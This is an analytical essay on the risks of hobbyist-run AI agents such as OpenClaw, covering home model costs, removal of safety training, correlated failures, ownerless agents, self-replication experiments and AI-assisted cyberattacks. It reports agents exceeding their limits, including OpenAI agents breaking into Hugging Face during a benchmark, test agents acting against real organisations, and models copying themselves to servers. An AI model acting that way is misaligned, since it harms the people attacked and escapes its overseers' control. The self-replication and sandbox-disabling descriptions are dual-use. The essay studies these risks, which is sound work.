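Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) estimated that open models lag closed ones by 4.4 months and that the time horizon of closed models, the length of task they can complete, doubles every 5.5 months. The best closed models could therefore do tasks 1.74 times as long as the best open models could. With METR's newer doubling time of 3.6 months, the same lag gives a ratio of 2.3. If the best closed model has a time horizon of 27 hours, the best open model would have one of about 12 hours, which is still long enough for most of what a household would ask of an agent.

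### What fits on a home computer

The models in these comparisons are far too big for most home computers. Kimi K3.1 Pro has 2.8 trillion parameters and uses about 104 billion of them at a time, according to TechNode's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (2026). The memory a model needs, in bytes, is roughly its number of parameters times the bits per parameter, divided by eight. Even compressed to four bits per parameter, Kimi needs 1,400 gigabytes, which would take 59 gaming cards with 24 gigabytes each.

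Renting the hardware is expensive. If Kimi needs sixteen data-centre cards and each costs $2 an hour, the bill is $768 a day, even when the agent is idle. A hobbyist who wants Kimi will therefore almost always use an API, where the host can still read the requests.

NVIDIA's *Install a local-first AI agent* recommends much smaller models for running OpenClaw on its cards:

| Memory on the card | Recommended model | Size at four bits per parameter |
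|---|---|---|
| 6–8 GB | Qwen 3.5 4B | 2 GB |
| 12–16 GB | Qwen 3.5 9B or Gemma 4 12B | 4.5–6 GB |
| 24 GB or more | Qwen3.6 27B | 13.5 GB |

The number before the B is the model's parameter count in billions. The rest of the memory has to hold the conversation. NVIDIA advises room for at least 32,000 tokens and preferably 64,000, while Kimi can take about a million. An agent with less room has to shorten its conversations sooner, and may lose instructions as Summer Yue's agent did.

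Stronger compression can fit a bigger model on a cheap graphics card, but it makes the model less accurate. Bartlett (2026), in *A 27B for your 12 GB card. It lost one field*, tested a version of Qwen3.8 27B compressed to 7.2 gigabytes, about two bits per parameter. It ran 1.8 times as fast as the four-bit version but got only 12 of 47 cases right on a routing test, compared with 19 for the four-bit version.

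### What it costs

A used RTX 3060, which usually has 12 gigabytes of memory, sold for a median of $300 across the 107 sales Bartlett checked in September. Memory is scarce this year, so prices like this may not last. Bartlett had just corrected used-card prices in 23 articles after a reader spotted an outdated one.

An earlier version of OpenClaw's *Local models* suggested two fully equipped Mac Studios or about $30,000 worth of graphics cards. The current version offers an installer that checks the computer, recommends a model, downloads it and tests whether it can call a tool. The smallest option needs 8 gigabytes of memory. The installer removes much of the skill barrier, although the guide doesn't guarantee speed.

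Whether a home model saves money depends on how much the agent does. Suppose a computer costs $1,500, draws 400 watts when working and 60 when idle, and electricity is 17 cents per kilowatt-hour. An agent that wakes every half-hour and works for a minute each time uses about $9 of electricity a month. The same wake-ups on Claude Sonnet 5.5 cost $58 with 20,000 tokens of context, so the computer pays for itself in about two and a half years. With 100,000 tokens they cost $288, and it takes less than six months. (The comparison flatters the home model, which is weaker and may not have room for that much context.)

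Once the operator owns the computer, running the agent for an extra hour costs about six cents. Price then barely limits how long the agent runs, and no prepaid balance will run out and stop it if it gets stuck in a loop overnight. The machine's speed still limits how much text the agent can produce in a day.

### How home models perform as agents

Opinions of the 27-billion-parameter models vary. Migdał (2026), in *Qwen 3.6 27B is the sweet spot for local development*, had been disappointed by earlier local models but called the sister model, Qwen 3.6, the first that made sense as a general intelligence. Ellis (2026), in *Local Qwen isn't a worse Opus, it's a different tool*, used local Qwen models in a small software business and found that the graphics card paid for itself within two or three months. But Ellis couldn't trust the model to run unsupervised, because it hallucinated and got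 stuck in endless loops, especially when compressed to fit a consumer card.

Benchmarks can miss this sort of failure. Botmonster Tech's *Can Inkling 2 Mini replace Qwen 27B for local coding?* (2026) describes a 26-billion-parameter model that beats Qwen3.8 27B on most published coding tests and writes about 200 tokens a second on two older gaming cards. In the first independent test on real coding work, it ranked below Qwen because it read the code but edited no files.

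Small models also fail in ways that a chat wouldn't reveal. One may write a tool request as ordinary text instead of in the format OpenClaw requires, and OpenClaw then usually runs nothing and logs a warning. For models that work poorly with too many tools, OpenClaw has a "lean mode" that removes the browser, scheduling and messaging tools, among others. This limits what the agent can do, though it was meant as a technical fix and not a safety measure, and it leaves the command line in place. OpenClaw no longer turns lean mode on during setup, and now usually lets local models look up tools as they need them, so home agents are losing this limit as the software improves.

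An unreliable agent can still do harm. A model that skips a file edit does no harm, but one stuck in a loop can repeat a harmful command. OpenClaw's earlier guide warned that small or heavily compressed models "leak safety" and make prompt injection harder to defend against.

### What hobbyists choose

OpenRouter's counts leave out models run at home, and the indirect evidence on what hobbyists prefer is mixed. In the Reddit posts that Ma and colleagues analysed, writers discussing what they valued mentioned the agent's costs, access, records, approvals and installation disproportionately often, but not the model itself. Running a model at home would end the unexpected bills that many writers complained about, but would give them more to install and maintain.

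Hardware Corner's *OpenClaw (local)* describes running the model locally as trading better performance for privacy and control. I suspect that most hobbyists still pay for a hosted model for difficult work. Cheap open models should do better with routine work, such as checking an inbox every half-hour. Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026) predicts that they will take a growing share of the API market for repetitive tasks.

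Some companies choose local models because of their customers. In *How Caktus Runs and Uses Local Models*, McNulty and Copeland (2026) explain that some clients of their software firm forbid cloud AI altogether. The firm runs models on its own two-card workstation and confines agents with unrestricted permissions to isolated virtual machines, away from client code and data. Its clients can therefore still limit what its agents do, even though no model provider can, but a hobbyist with the same workstation has no clients to set such limits.

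### Kimi K3.1 Pro's missing training data

A developer can limit a home agent only before publishing the weights. Moonshot tried to do so with Kimi K3.1 Pro. The model scored 65.7% on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of coding agents, just behind Claude Opus 5.5 at 66.4%, according to Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog*. Kimi had also become good at breaking into software.

Maier (2026) explains in *Kimi K3.1 Pro* that Moonshot traced this skill to security material in the general training data and to security tasks in the later reinforcement learning, where a model practises tasks and learns from its scores. The company removed both and kept the ordinary programming tasks. It then tested the model on recently disclosed flaws in programs such as the Linux kernel. The agent got the source code, the compiled program and a short hint, and had three attempts to make the program run code the agent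 had chosen.

| Model | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3, the predecessor | 33.3% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro as released | 81.0% |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash, another open model | 85.7% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro without the data removal | 90.5% |

The removal doubled the failure rate, from 9.5% to 19%. Without the removal, the score would have risen by 57.2 points over K3, so Moonshot gave up only about a sixth of the gain. Extra attempts could make up for the loss. If attempts were independent and all tasks equally hard, the released model would solve about 42% of tasks per attempt and 94% within five attempts, compared with 90.5% within three for the unrestricted version. This overstates the effect, because the model will fail some tasks every time.

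Moonshot wanted to avoid extending what freely available models could do in hacking, and said that K3.1 Pro was still behind closed models that had been public for at least three months. It also argued that defenders benefit from open access, for example when they audit old code. Independent evidence makes a lag plausible. Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, found a gap of 6-7 months for Z.ai's GLM-5.3, the top open model on Epoch AI's index of hacking skills.

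Moonshot also had its own reasons for restraint. It sells access to its models and was under pressure from Washington, where Mozilla reports that officials had recently debated a ban and decided against it. So commercial and political pressure can affect a hobbyist's model even if the hobbyist never pays the developer, but only through decisions the developer makes before release.

### How long such limits last

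Users can undo some safety training themselves. CTC Sentinel's *Guardrails Under Test* (2026) discusses "abliterated" open-weight models, from which users have removed the training to refuse harmful requests. Missing knowledge should be harder to restore than refusals are to remove, because someone has to teach the model a skill it lacks.

Retraining a model of Kimi's size takes data-centre hardware and expertise that few hobbyists have. But only one well-equipped group has to do it, because that group can then publish the altered weights for everyone else. The 90.5% score shows that the same underlying model can learn the skill. The UK AI Security Institute, quoted by The Decoder, describes the growing hacking ability of open models as "a persistent and irreversible risk of misuse".

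An operator who wants a better hacking model may not have to retrain anything. Moonshot's own figures show that DeepSeek V4.1-Flash scored higher than the released Kimi. The DeepSeek model may also be easier to run at home, since OpenClaw's guide lists software for running the earlier DeepSeek V4 Flash on a Mac. Moonshot's restraint can limit what hobbyists can get only if other developers of open models show the same restraint.

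## How large could the harm from privately run agents be?

The known harms from privately run agents are small: some deleted emails, a lost place in a gym class, an attack on one programmer's reputation. How much worse they could get depends on what each agent can do and how many agents there are. People who study AI risk disagree about which matters more.

### Small budgets and large numbers

One view is that hobbyists matter little because they have small budgets and weaker models, while AI companies run the strongest unreleased systems on a large scale. METR seems closest to this view. It hasn't called hobbyists harmless, but it has put much of its effort into developers' own systems. In 2024 it analysed "rogue replication", in which AI agents copy themselves, acquire resources and evade shutdown. According to PulseAugur's *METR researchers warn rogue AI agents could multiply and acquire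 resources*, an AI-written summary, METR thought authorities probably couldn't shut down hidden clusters of such agents. It still gave low priority to a separate test threshold for this threat and concentrated on measuring general autonomy. In 2026 it studied whether models could start unauthorised deployments inside AI companies, which 80,000 Hours covered in *Landmark new METR report*.

Several of the most serious known incidents of 2026 also came from organisations. *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026) reports that models from Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta all reached real systems during security tests over the summer. *The OpenAI hacking case shows corporate liability can work* (Lopez, 2026) describes how about 700 OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, a site for sharing models, while trying to score well on a benchmark. A hobbyist with a budget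 of $100 a month could spend only 14 cents a month on each of 700 agents.

A test by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) complicates the comparison. Its staff gave agents a cybersecurity challenge, with access to the open internet and some safety filters off. UK AISI's *Incident Report* discloses that in 10 of 122 runs, an agent took unsanctioned action against real people and organisations. A private individual can run an agent at home under much the same conditions, with an open-weight model and no approval prompts. The institute's security team noticed unusual data transfers and contained the problem within about an hour of discovering it. A hobbyist has no security team and might never report a similar problem even after noticing it.

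The opposing view is that many agents with shared flaws and no oversight could together cause great harm. Reid and colleagues argue that when agents interact on public infrastructure with no central authority, failures appear "at population scale". They were writing for organisations, but their description fits private operators well. Air, Volkov and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate*, write that even people with few resources may soon be able to deploy agents that copy themselves.

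### When many agents fail together

Internet scans suggest that 300,000 is a plausible number of private agents. If each had a 0.1% chance of making a harmful error on any given day, and the errors were independent, about 300 agents would fail each day, rarely fewer than 250 or more than 350. If each error cost $300, a figure invented for illustration, the damage would be $90,000 a day, or about $33 million a year, nearly all of it in losses too small to sue over.

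If every error came from one skill that all the agents use, and that skill went wrong on one day in a thousand, the average would still be 300 failures a day. But the failures would all fall on that one day, when all 300,000 agents would fail and together do $90 million of damage.

Most real cases would fall between these extremes. The standard deviation of the daily number of failures is

σ = √(Np(1 − p)[1 + (N − 1)ρ])

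where N is the number of agents, p is each agent's daily chance of failure and ρ is the correlation between any two agents' failures. With the figures above, σ is 17 if ρ is zero. A correlation of only 0.01 raises it to about 950. A link too weak to notice between two agents can therefore dominate the risk from a large population.

Each operator faces the same 0.1% risk either way, so none has a reason to avoid the skill that everyone else uses. An insurer would have a reason, because it could pay 300 claims a day out of premiums but might not survive 300,000 at once. Most hobbyists' agents have no insurer, so nobody has a financial reason to monitor the total harm.

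The framework is the most obvious part that agents share. *Security of OpenClaw Agents* (Wang, Ba and colleagues, 2026) cites a finding by the company Oasis Security that a malicious web page could take over an OpenClaw agent on the visitor's own computer. Agents also depend on a few popular models. If a provider changes one of them, thousands of agents may start behaving differently on the same day, without any operator installing anything. Operators who run an open-weight model at home avoid these sudden changes, but the model's existing faults remain.

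Skill registries are a third source of shared flaws. The same survey cites Cisco's finding that 26% of about 31,000 public skills had at least one vulnerability. Many of these skills may never hurt anyone, since an attacker would have to exploit the vulnerability first. But if 5% of the 300,000 agents had the same skill and its author released a bad update, 15,000 agents could fail in a day, causing as many failures as independent errors would in 50 days.

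Vetting doesn't prevent this kind of failure. The security company CrowdStrike sells mainly to organisations with procurement departments, yet Microsoft estimated that a faulty CrowdStrike update crashed 8.5 million Windows computers in July 2024.

Private installations probably differ from one another more than office computers do, so they are less likely to fail at the same time. They use different models, schedules and permissions, and a skill that wrongly deletes email does nothing if the agent has no mailbox login. The value of ρ for private agents is unknown. Sharing also helps because one fix can protect everyone who installs it.

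### Agents that outlast their operators' attention

Some agents have no attentive operator to install a fix.

| Kind of agent | Does it exist? | What would stop it |
|---|---|---|
| Forgotten installation | Almost certainly, in unknown numbers | An empty balance, an expired card or a power cut |
| Agent with its own payment card or wallet | Very likely | Its operator, or the card company if it uses a card |
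| Agent whose owner the public can't identify | Yes, MJ Rathbun was one | Its operator, model provider or platform |
| Agent with its own money and server, and no owner | Only described | The server company, if it notices |

OpenClaw agents are easy to forget because their heartbeats run without a message from the operator. A forgotten agent could run for years on a subscription that renews automatically, or on an open-weight model at home that uses little electricity. Its operator might not notice if an attacker took it over.

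Lopez thinks that agents with web access, an email account and a cryptocurrency wallet "almost certainly exist already". One OpenClaw user on Reddit was arranging a debit card for an agent. Lopez imagines an agent called Lucy, which might start on a teenager's laptop, create a new wallet that only it controls and copy itself to a rented server. "No AI system like this has yet been documented," Lopez writes, though no technical barrier prevents one. Lopez founded the AI Rights Institute, which works on legal and economic rules for AI, and so has some interest in presenting the problem as urgent. But Lopez is right about the legal problem. California could sue over the Hugging Face attack because the agents belonged to OpenAI, whereas Lucy would have no owner to sue.

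Lucy would also have to pay for computing. The data-centre card on which Air and colleagues ran a 27-billion-parameter model costs $1 to $2 an hour to rent, or $720 to $1,440 for 30 days. An agent could pay less by using an API, but then the provider could cut it off. A hobbyist can support a useless agent out of wages, while an ownerless agent would have to earn or steal the money, so price limits it much more strictly. It could avoid rent by running on hijacked computers.

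### Can models copy themselves?

*RepliBench* (Black, Cooper Stickland and colleagues, 2025), a test built by the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), measures the skills an AI agent would need to self-replicate. The researchers tested five leading models on 86 tasks in 20 groups. The models could rent cloud computers, write programs that spread by themselves and copy model parameters out of lightly protected systems, but they had trouble passing identity checks and keeping copies running. The researchers concluded that the models posed no credible threat of self-replication at the time but were improving rapidly. UK AISI cautioned that a model could pass every part of the test and still fail to self-replicate. In results from the third quarter of 2025, UK AISI again found progress, but only in controlled, simplified environments.

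In May 2026, Air and colleagues at Palisade Research tested whether an agent could break into a deliberately vulnerable server, copy a model and its framework there, and get the copy to answer requests. The Claude and GPT models were accessed through an API, so they copied an open-weight model instead of themselves.

| Model running the agent | Model it copied | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 (May 2025) | Qwen3.5-122B | 6% |
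| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | Qwen3.5-122B | 81% |
| GPT-5 (August 2025) | Qwen3.5-122B | 0% |
| GPT-5.4 (March 2026) | Qwen3.5-122B | 33% |
| Qwen3.5-122B | Itself | 19% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | Itself | 33% |

These rates exclude runs in which the model refused the task. GPT-5.4 refused more than half the time, and its rate falls to 15% if refusals count as failures.

The last row matters most for hobbyists, because NVIDIA recommends that model, Qwen3.6-27B, to OpenClaw users with a 24-gigabyte card. In a separate demonstration, the model copied itself from a machine in Canada to others in the United States, Finland and India in 2 hours 41 minutes, after a single instruction. The researchers used data-centre cards, and the compressed version of the model that fits on a gaming card may do worse.

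Real servers would be harder targets. Each server in the experiment had one easy flaw and no defences, and the agent had the address to attack. A target also needed a graphics card big enough for the model, and Air and colleagues think finding reachable, vulnerable servers with such cards would probably be the main bottleneck. Later copies also did worse. Qwen3.5-122B succeeded in 19% of runs at the first stage, 9% at the second and 6% at the third. With one attempt at each, it would complete all three about one time in 1,000, though an agent that could retry would have better odds.

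In *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter* (October 2026), Zhou and Freeman of Anthropic examined whether cheap household devices could replace those servers. A 9-billion-parameter model set up a working model on eight of nine types of hardware. GLM-5.2, a stronger open-weight model, copied files across a network of eight simulated Android devices and reached all of them in four of five trials.

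The Dispute Index's *Anthropic's self-replicating AI warning and its critics* (2026) describes the limits of this second experiment, which the researchers disclosed. The devices had an open connection that required no login, and they were too small to run GLM-5.2, which ran on a separate server. Gregory Kurtzer, the founder of Rocky Linux, objected that the experiments showed neither self-replication nor hacking. He has a point, since the model could not have run on the devices it reached.

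A network of household devices would also be slow. A 26-billion-parameter model that Zhou and Freeman split across 15 Android TV boxes produced 0.39 tokens a second. At that speed, a post as long as the attack on Shambaugh would take about an hour to write. Zhou and Freeman expect the number of copies to double over days rather than hours. If it doubled every four days, people would have to remove about 16% of the copies each day to stop the growth. The owner of a TV box is even less likely than a hobbyist to look for a copy. The researchers roughly estimate that small models could match GLM-5.2's ability by the end of 2026.

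Copies that spread in this way would not necessarily improve. *Self-Replicating Language Models* (Hintze, 2026) found that small language models can replicate and evolve under selection, but that having a large model reproduce by teaching its offspring is still technically and economically infeasible.

According to Air and colleagues, the UK AI Security Institute had seen no spontaneous attempts at self-replication in its tests. This is less reassuring about private agents than about developers' systems, because a private operator can tell an agent to copy itself, just as ChaosGPT's operator told it to destroy humanity.

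### Who was behind the autumn's cyberattacks?

There is much better evidence of people using agents to attack computers than of agents spreading by themselves. In September, Martin reported that software makers were fixing flaws at record rates but that attacks had not risen comparably. On 24 November, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) said that it had seen "a marked rise" since September. The NCSC attributed this to agent frameworks designed for security testing, which attackers combined with cheap open models or illegally resold access to closed ones (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks*). The attackers exploited no new kinds of weakness, and ordinary good practice would have prevented nearly everything the NCSC saw.

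The FBI then warned on 5 December that hackers had been using AI agents to attack governments, police and critical infrastructure around the world since at least October. According to The Hacker News' *FBI Warns Hackers Are Using Autonomous AI to Attack Government* (2026), the agents automate the steps of a break-in while humans still direct the attacks. The FBI gave no count of incidents. The American cybersecurity agency CISA said it had responded to "numerous" cases, but did not separate attempts from successful break-ins.

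Much of the FBI's warning concerned ARTEX, a free security-testing tool released in July. GitHub took it down on 8 October after reports of abuse. One count found 8,427 ARTEX control pages exposed to the internet between June and late November, and 7,596 of them, or 90%, first appeared after the takedown. Some belong to legitimate testers. Still, the count shows that a platform can do little to stop a free program once people have copies.

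The attackers identified so far don't resemble hobbyists. Microsoft linked ARTEX to Storm-0940, a group aligned with the Chinese state. The group's agents tried to sign in to the cloud systems of more than 2,250 organisations. CrowdStrike linked ARTEX to another group in China, Vapor Panda, which targeted more than 200 organisations and planted malware at nine.

An earlier case is better evidence of what an individual can do. Anthropic (2025) described a cybercriminal who used Claude Code to steal data for extortion, potentially affecting at least 17 organisations in a month. The operation ran on Anthropic's service, and Anthropic disrupted it. Axios' *AI-powered cybercrime is getting easier* (2026) reported in July that open-weight models were giving attackers more options outside monitored services.

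The share of the autumn attacks that came from individuals is unknown. *FBI issues new warning over AI cyberattacks targeting U.S. government* (Skinner, 2026) notes that the FBI did not identify those responsible or announce any arrests. The NCSC said that the tools let a typical attacker work faster and more persistently at lower cost, but added no new capability. Lower costs probably matter more to someone working alone than to a state that already employs hackers.

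According to press accounts of the two warnings, the agencies named only frameworks made for security testing, not OpenClaw, Hermes Agent or any other framework for personal errands. Ordinary hobbyists are therefore probably not driving the rise. But investigators can name only the tools they recognise. Constantin (2026), in *FBI says ARTEX shows a shift to 'largely automated cyberattacks'*, notes that ARTEX's name can appear in its web traffic and file names. An OpenClaw agent that broke into a network with ordinary commands might leave no such label.

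## Does hobbyist use change what companies build and allow?

OpenClaw's author, Peter Steinberger, announced in February 2026 that he was joining OpenAI. The same month, three South Korean internet companies told their employees not to run his software at work. Hobbyists' agents could therefore be leading companies to give agents more autonomy, or making companies more careful.

### What companies took from OpenClaw

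OpenAI and Meta both wanted Steinberger. Roytburg (2026), in *Who is OpenClaw creator Peter Steinberger?*, reports that Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, approached him personally. Steinberger said the project was costing him up to $10,000 a month, and that he chose OpenAI for access to its "latest toys". OpenAI agreed to support the foundation that would look after OpenClaw. Some critics thought he was selling out, because OpenClaw had let people keep their agent's memory on their own machines instead of in a company's cloud.

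The success of a hobby project clearly affected whom OpenAI hired, but its effect on what OpenAI built is harder to trace. OpenAI unveiled personal agents called Dots on 29 September. They run on its GPT-6 Astra model, and each has its own cloud computer, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI takes on Meta Muse with always-on Dots agents*. CBS News' *Sam Altman unveils "dots," OpenAI's new AI personal agent* lists scheduling meetings, arranging travel and debugging computer systems among their tasks.

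This sequence doesn't show that OpenClaw shaped Dots. *OpenAI unveils its Muse competitor* (Capelouto, 2026) presents Dots as a response to Muse, the personal agent that Meta had launched three weeks earlier. OpenAI could also build on its own earlier work. Three days before Dots launched, the software developer Reece wrote in *Muse's mission* (2026) that OpenAI had shipped all the pieces of such a product months earlier. ChatGPT Work already gave each user a server like Muse's, but few people knew about it. OpenClaw probably had some influence on Dots because Steinberger was at OpenAI, though he may have had little to do with them.

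The evidence for Muse is much better. The Chinese news report *上线12天跑赢ChatGPT，Meta爆款AI自曝老底，灵魂文件来自OpenClaw*, from 华尔街见闻, describes how Ansh Nanda, co-founder of an AI app, told Muse to fetch OpenClaw's public code and compare it with its own files. Muse reported that it had the same files, including SOUL.md and MEMORY.md, and that the main sentences of its SOUL.md matched OpenClaw's almost word for word.

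An agent's account of itself is weak evidence, but Nat Friedman, who runs product at Meta's superintelligence lab, then confirmed the main point. He said his team had built Muse from scratch, strongly inspired by OpenClaw. Asked why even the file names were the same, he replied that Steinberger had got these things exactly right. Friedman had tried OpenClaw in January and bought hundreds of Mac minis for the lab. Begeek's *Meta ne le cache plus* (2026) reports that a Meta spokesperson, asked for comment, pointed to Friedman's post. Meta has therefore acknowledged borrowing the design. Whether it also copied code is unknown, but OpenClaw's licence would have allowed that.

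Other companies built directly on OpenClaw, so the influence is plain from the products themselves:

| Company product | Link to OpenClaw | What the evidence shows |
|---|---|---|
| Meta's Muse | Same way of organising the agent's character and memory | Influence, acknowledged by Meta |
| OpenAI's Dots | Launched seven months after OpenAI hired Steinberger | Order of events only |
| Microsoft's ClawPilot, in internal tests by May | A desktop environment based on OpenClaw | Direct derivation |
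| Nvidia's NemoClaw | A protective wrapper around OpenClaw | Direct derivation |
| Tencent's ClawPro | A version of OpenClaw with access controls for businesses | Direct derivation |

These may be typical. Eykholt and colleagues write that companies' agents are often inspired by influential open-source projects or copied directly from them, but they give no count.

### The limits Meta added

Friedman said that Muse was meant to be like OpenClaw but safe, easy to use and able to serve billions of people. Each user's agent runs on a separate virtual machine in Meta's cloud, where other people's agents can't reach it. A second agent, Sentinel, must approve every connection to the outside internet. Passwords and payment details are stored separately so that Muse can use them without seeing them, and each purchase uses a single-use card number. Muse must also ask its user before it sends an email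 or places an order, and it keeps a record of what it does.

OpenClaw, by contrast, can send a message for its operator without asking. Meta thus kept much of the hobbyists' design but restored the approval step that AutoGPT had in 2023, at least for sensitive actions. It had good reasons to do so, because a mistake that embarrasses one hobbyist could, if Muse made it, affect millions of users, who could seek damages from a rich company.

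Extra protection doesn't always work well, since most of the attacks by Pirch and colleagues also succeeded against NemoClaw.

Meta also removed a limit that does affect hobbyists, the cost of running an agent. An OpenClaw agent on its default settings can cost hundreds of dollars a month in wake-ups alone. Muse is free for what Zuckerberg called "a huge number of tokens", so its users have little financial reason to make the agent do less. Meta pays for the computing and has some reason to cut waste, but it expects to profit later from a small fee on transactions, so it will also earn more when the agent buys more. Meta promised to keep conversations with Muse away from its advertising business (Constantin, 2026, *Meta launches Muse, a personal AI agent*).

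Muse had about 2.8 million installations in its first 12 days. CNA reported in *Meta puts Muse agent at heart of AI strategy* (2026) that, according to Zuckerberg, more than 10 million people in the United States and Canada had set up accounts by 21 October. That is far more than any well-supported estimate for OpenClaw. Meta can advertise a free app to an enormous audience, so Muse's growth isn't necessarily a sign that the public wants autonomous agents. The research company Apptopia found that over 95% of Muse's early users also used Facebook.

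Muse's users are also mostly private people, who have no security team or procurement process. Meta's decision to copy OpenClaw shows what it thinks consumers want, but is little evidence of what banks want. Reid and colleagues asked marketplaces, insurers, financial companies and startups how they were using agents in mid-2026, and found that companies kept agents that deal with outsiders to narrow jobs, such as extracting information from submitted documents. The companies gave more freedom to internal agents, such as coding assistants, when staff or software could check the output. Even most of the agent startups that Reid and colleagues knew of were selling tightly limited agents. This was a small selection of companies, but it gives no sign that OpenClaw's popularity had led cautious buyers to allow agents more freedom.

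Dots could bring the two markets closer together. Capelouto reports that they work with Slack and Microsoft Teams, which many offices use. Bonifacic (2026) says in *Dots are OpenAI's new personal agents* that users will soon be able to control several Dots at once. An employee who likes a personal agent at home may ask for the same one at work.

### Bans on OpenClaw

The South Korean companies were Naver, Kakao and Danggeun, which runs a marketplace for second-hand goods. FNNews' *AI Freely Controls Computers* (2026) reports that all three had notified staff of restrictions by 8 February. Kakao's restrictions covered its corporate network and work devices, and Danggeun blocked access to both OpenClaw and Moltbook. The Korean news site Asiae called these the first restrictions on this scale since the same industry acted against the Chinese model DeepSeek a year earlier.

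The companies seem to have banned OpenClaw because the access it asks for worried them, not because its agents had done damage. Kakao said it wanted to protect company information, and Bizhankook, another Korean outlet, reports that the companies judged their existing security systems unable to control agents with access to internal systems. The bans came before the attack on Scott Shambaugh and the deletion of Summer Yue's email.

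Naver's ban did not cover all agents. The company has also adopted Claude Code across its whole engineering organisation, in what Anthropic promotes as one of the largest such deals in Asia, according to Edaily. Claude Code can run commands on a computer too, but Naver has a contract with its supplier. The comparison isn't exact, since a programming agent doesn't normally need access to anybody's WhatsApp account. Still, Naver seems to have favoured a supplier it could hold to account, not necessarily an agent with less autonomy.

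Meta reportedly banned OpenClaw as well, in mid-February, but the evidence is weaker. One source is OECD's *OpenClaw AI Agent Faces Security Vulnerabilities and Corporate Bans* (2026), whose text is AI-generated. The other is Adversa AI's *OpenClaw proved high-agency AI works*, which attributes the ban to an internal incident. Adversa AI sells security for AI systems, so its argument that companies need a security strategy instead of a ban suits its business. If the reports are right, Meta banned OpenClaw a few weeks after Friedman bought hundreds of computers to run it on, and launched its own version seven months after the ban.

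Microsoft changed course in a similar way. Its chief executive, Satya Nadella, likened OpenClaw to a virus in February, and by May the company was testing ClawPilot internally, under the name Project Lobster. Nadella may still think OpenClaw is dangerous, since a company that considers a program unsafe on its employees' machines has a reason to build a version it can control. Either way, a ban or a harsh remark from an executive is weak evidence that a company will avoid autonomous agents for long.

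### Do the protections reach the free version?

OpenClaw already offered many protections when Eykholt and colleagues examined its code in February. The operator had to approve new devices and senders, containers could isolate tools and group chats, and the project used VirusTotal to scan skills for malicious code. The developers had also advertised formal verification, a mathematical check that software obeys its rules, but had withdrawn the files, so nobody outside the project could tell what they had verified.

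OpenClaw's sandbox is off by default. Without it, an agent can normally do anything on the computer that the operator can, including change OpenClaw's settings and code, so a successful prompt injection could in theory get the agent to switch off its own protections. OpenClaw 2.0 kept the sandbox off by default, even though companies had been selling more isolated versions for months.

Security options are less useful to a hobbyist than to a company, which can pay someone to set them correctly. OpenClaw's lists of permitted actions can apply to the whole installation, one agent, one session or one tool, with complicated rules about which takes precedence. Eykholt and colleagues warn that operators can easily write a policy that doesn't do what they intended, and that OpenClaw's automatic audit may not detect the mistake. They therefore recommend ready-made sandboxes that developers can add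 with a simple call, so that security doesn't depend on the operator's knowledge.

Meta's protections would be harder to transfer. Outsiders don't have Muse's source code, and some of the safeguards are services that someone has to run and pay for. A volunteer project could copy the idea of a separate store for passwords, but it couldn't give every user a free virtual machine. Container-based alternatives such as NanoClaw offer isolation, but a hobbyist who has already installed OpenClaw would have to switch to benefit from it.

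Boris Cherny's changes, which made OpenClaw cheaper to run with Claude, brought a company's work into the free version, but Anthropic benefited from them directly. It is less clear which company would benefit from paying to make a hobbyist's agent safer for strangers. OpenAI may have the strongest reason, since it supports the foundation and lets people use ChatGPT subscriptions in OpenClaw, so a scandal could damage its reputation.

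### Agents that employees install themselves

An employee can bring a hobbyist's agent into a company without the company choosing it. Krebs on Security (2026) quotes the security company Snyk on engineers whose agents fix failing tests and propose code changes while the engineers are away from their desks. These testimonials are evidence that some people use such agents at work, but not that the practice is common, because Snyk picked them for being remarkable and sells products that protect software developers.

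The best network measurement comes from Bitsight, which matched exposed installations to the owners of their networks. Bitsight also has a commercial interest, since it sells security ratings of organisations. Its scans couldn't distinguish an employee's secret experiment from an installation that the security team had approved.

Scans also miss the most likely cases. Suppose 50 of a company's 1,000 employees run an agent without permission, 40 on laptops inside the office network and 10 on servers they rent themselves. If the company's firewall blocks connections from outside, a scanner finds none of the 40. It may find all of the other 10, but it will list them under the hosting company's name. The scan would then show no agents at the employer, even though 5% of its staff run one.

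An employer could get a better count by looking for OpenClaw's files on work computers and its traffic on the office network. This would still miss an agent on a home computer that logs in to a work email account. Kakao's restriction has the same gap, because it covers the company's network and devices, and an agent at home can log in with just a password.

A survey could in principle find these agents, but the results would depend heavily on the wording. Someone who pastes a paragraph into a chatbot without permission is also using unapproved AI, and there are probably many more such people than employees with their own agents. A security vendor would have an interest in counting both groups together.

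Companies also have to deal with agents that other people run. Reid and colleagues note that consumers' agents are starting to appear as users of customer service systems. A customer's OpenClaw agent exploited a gym's booking site, though the gym had never decided to allow agents. Such a company may tighten its website's checks even if it has no plans to use agents itself.

### Hidden demand or a free test bed?

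On one reading, hobbyist use reveals a demand for autonomy that doesn't show in what cautious buyers choose. A company may forbid autonomous agents that its employees want. Adversa AI reports that engineers in China charged 500 yuan (about $72) to install OpenClaw in person, so some people wanted the free program enough to pay for installation. Friedman's account of Muse fits this reading well.

On the other reading, hobbyists are unpaid testers. They discover problems that harm them or strangers, and buyers use these findings to write stricter rules. Muse also fits this reading, since Meta's separate machines and approval prompts address weaknesses that OpenClaw had made well known. However, no source shows that a particular failure led to a particular safeguard.

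Both readings can be true under the formula from Tomei and colleagues. In the earlier example, a buyer with λ = 1 valued the free-ranging agent at 20 and the bounded one at 50. If hobbyists' successes raise the free-ranging agent's expected return from 100 to 130, it is also worth 50, and the buyer is indifferent. If their accidents also show that its standard deviation is 110 instead of 80, its value drops back to 20. But a supplier who has watched those accidents might add limits that reduce the return to 120 and the standard deviation to 50. The buyer would value that agent at 70 and prefer it to the other two. It would do more than the original bounded agent but have more limits than OpenClaw.

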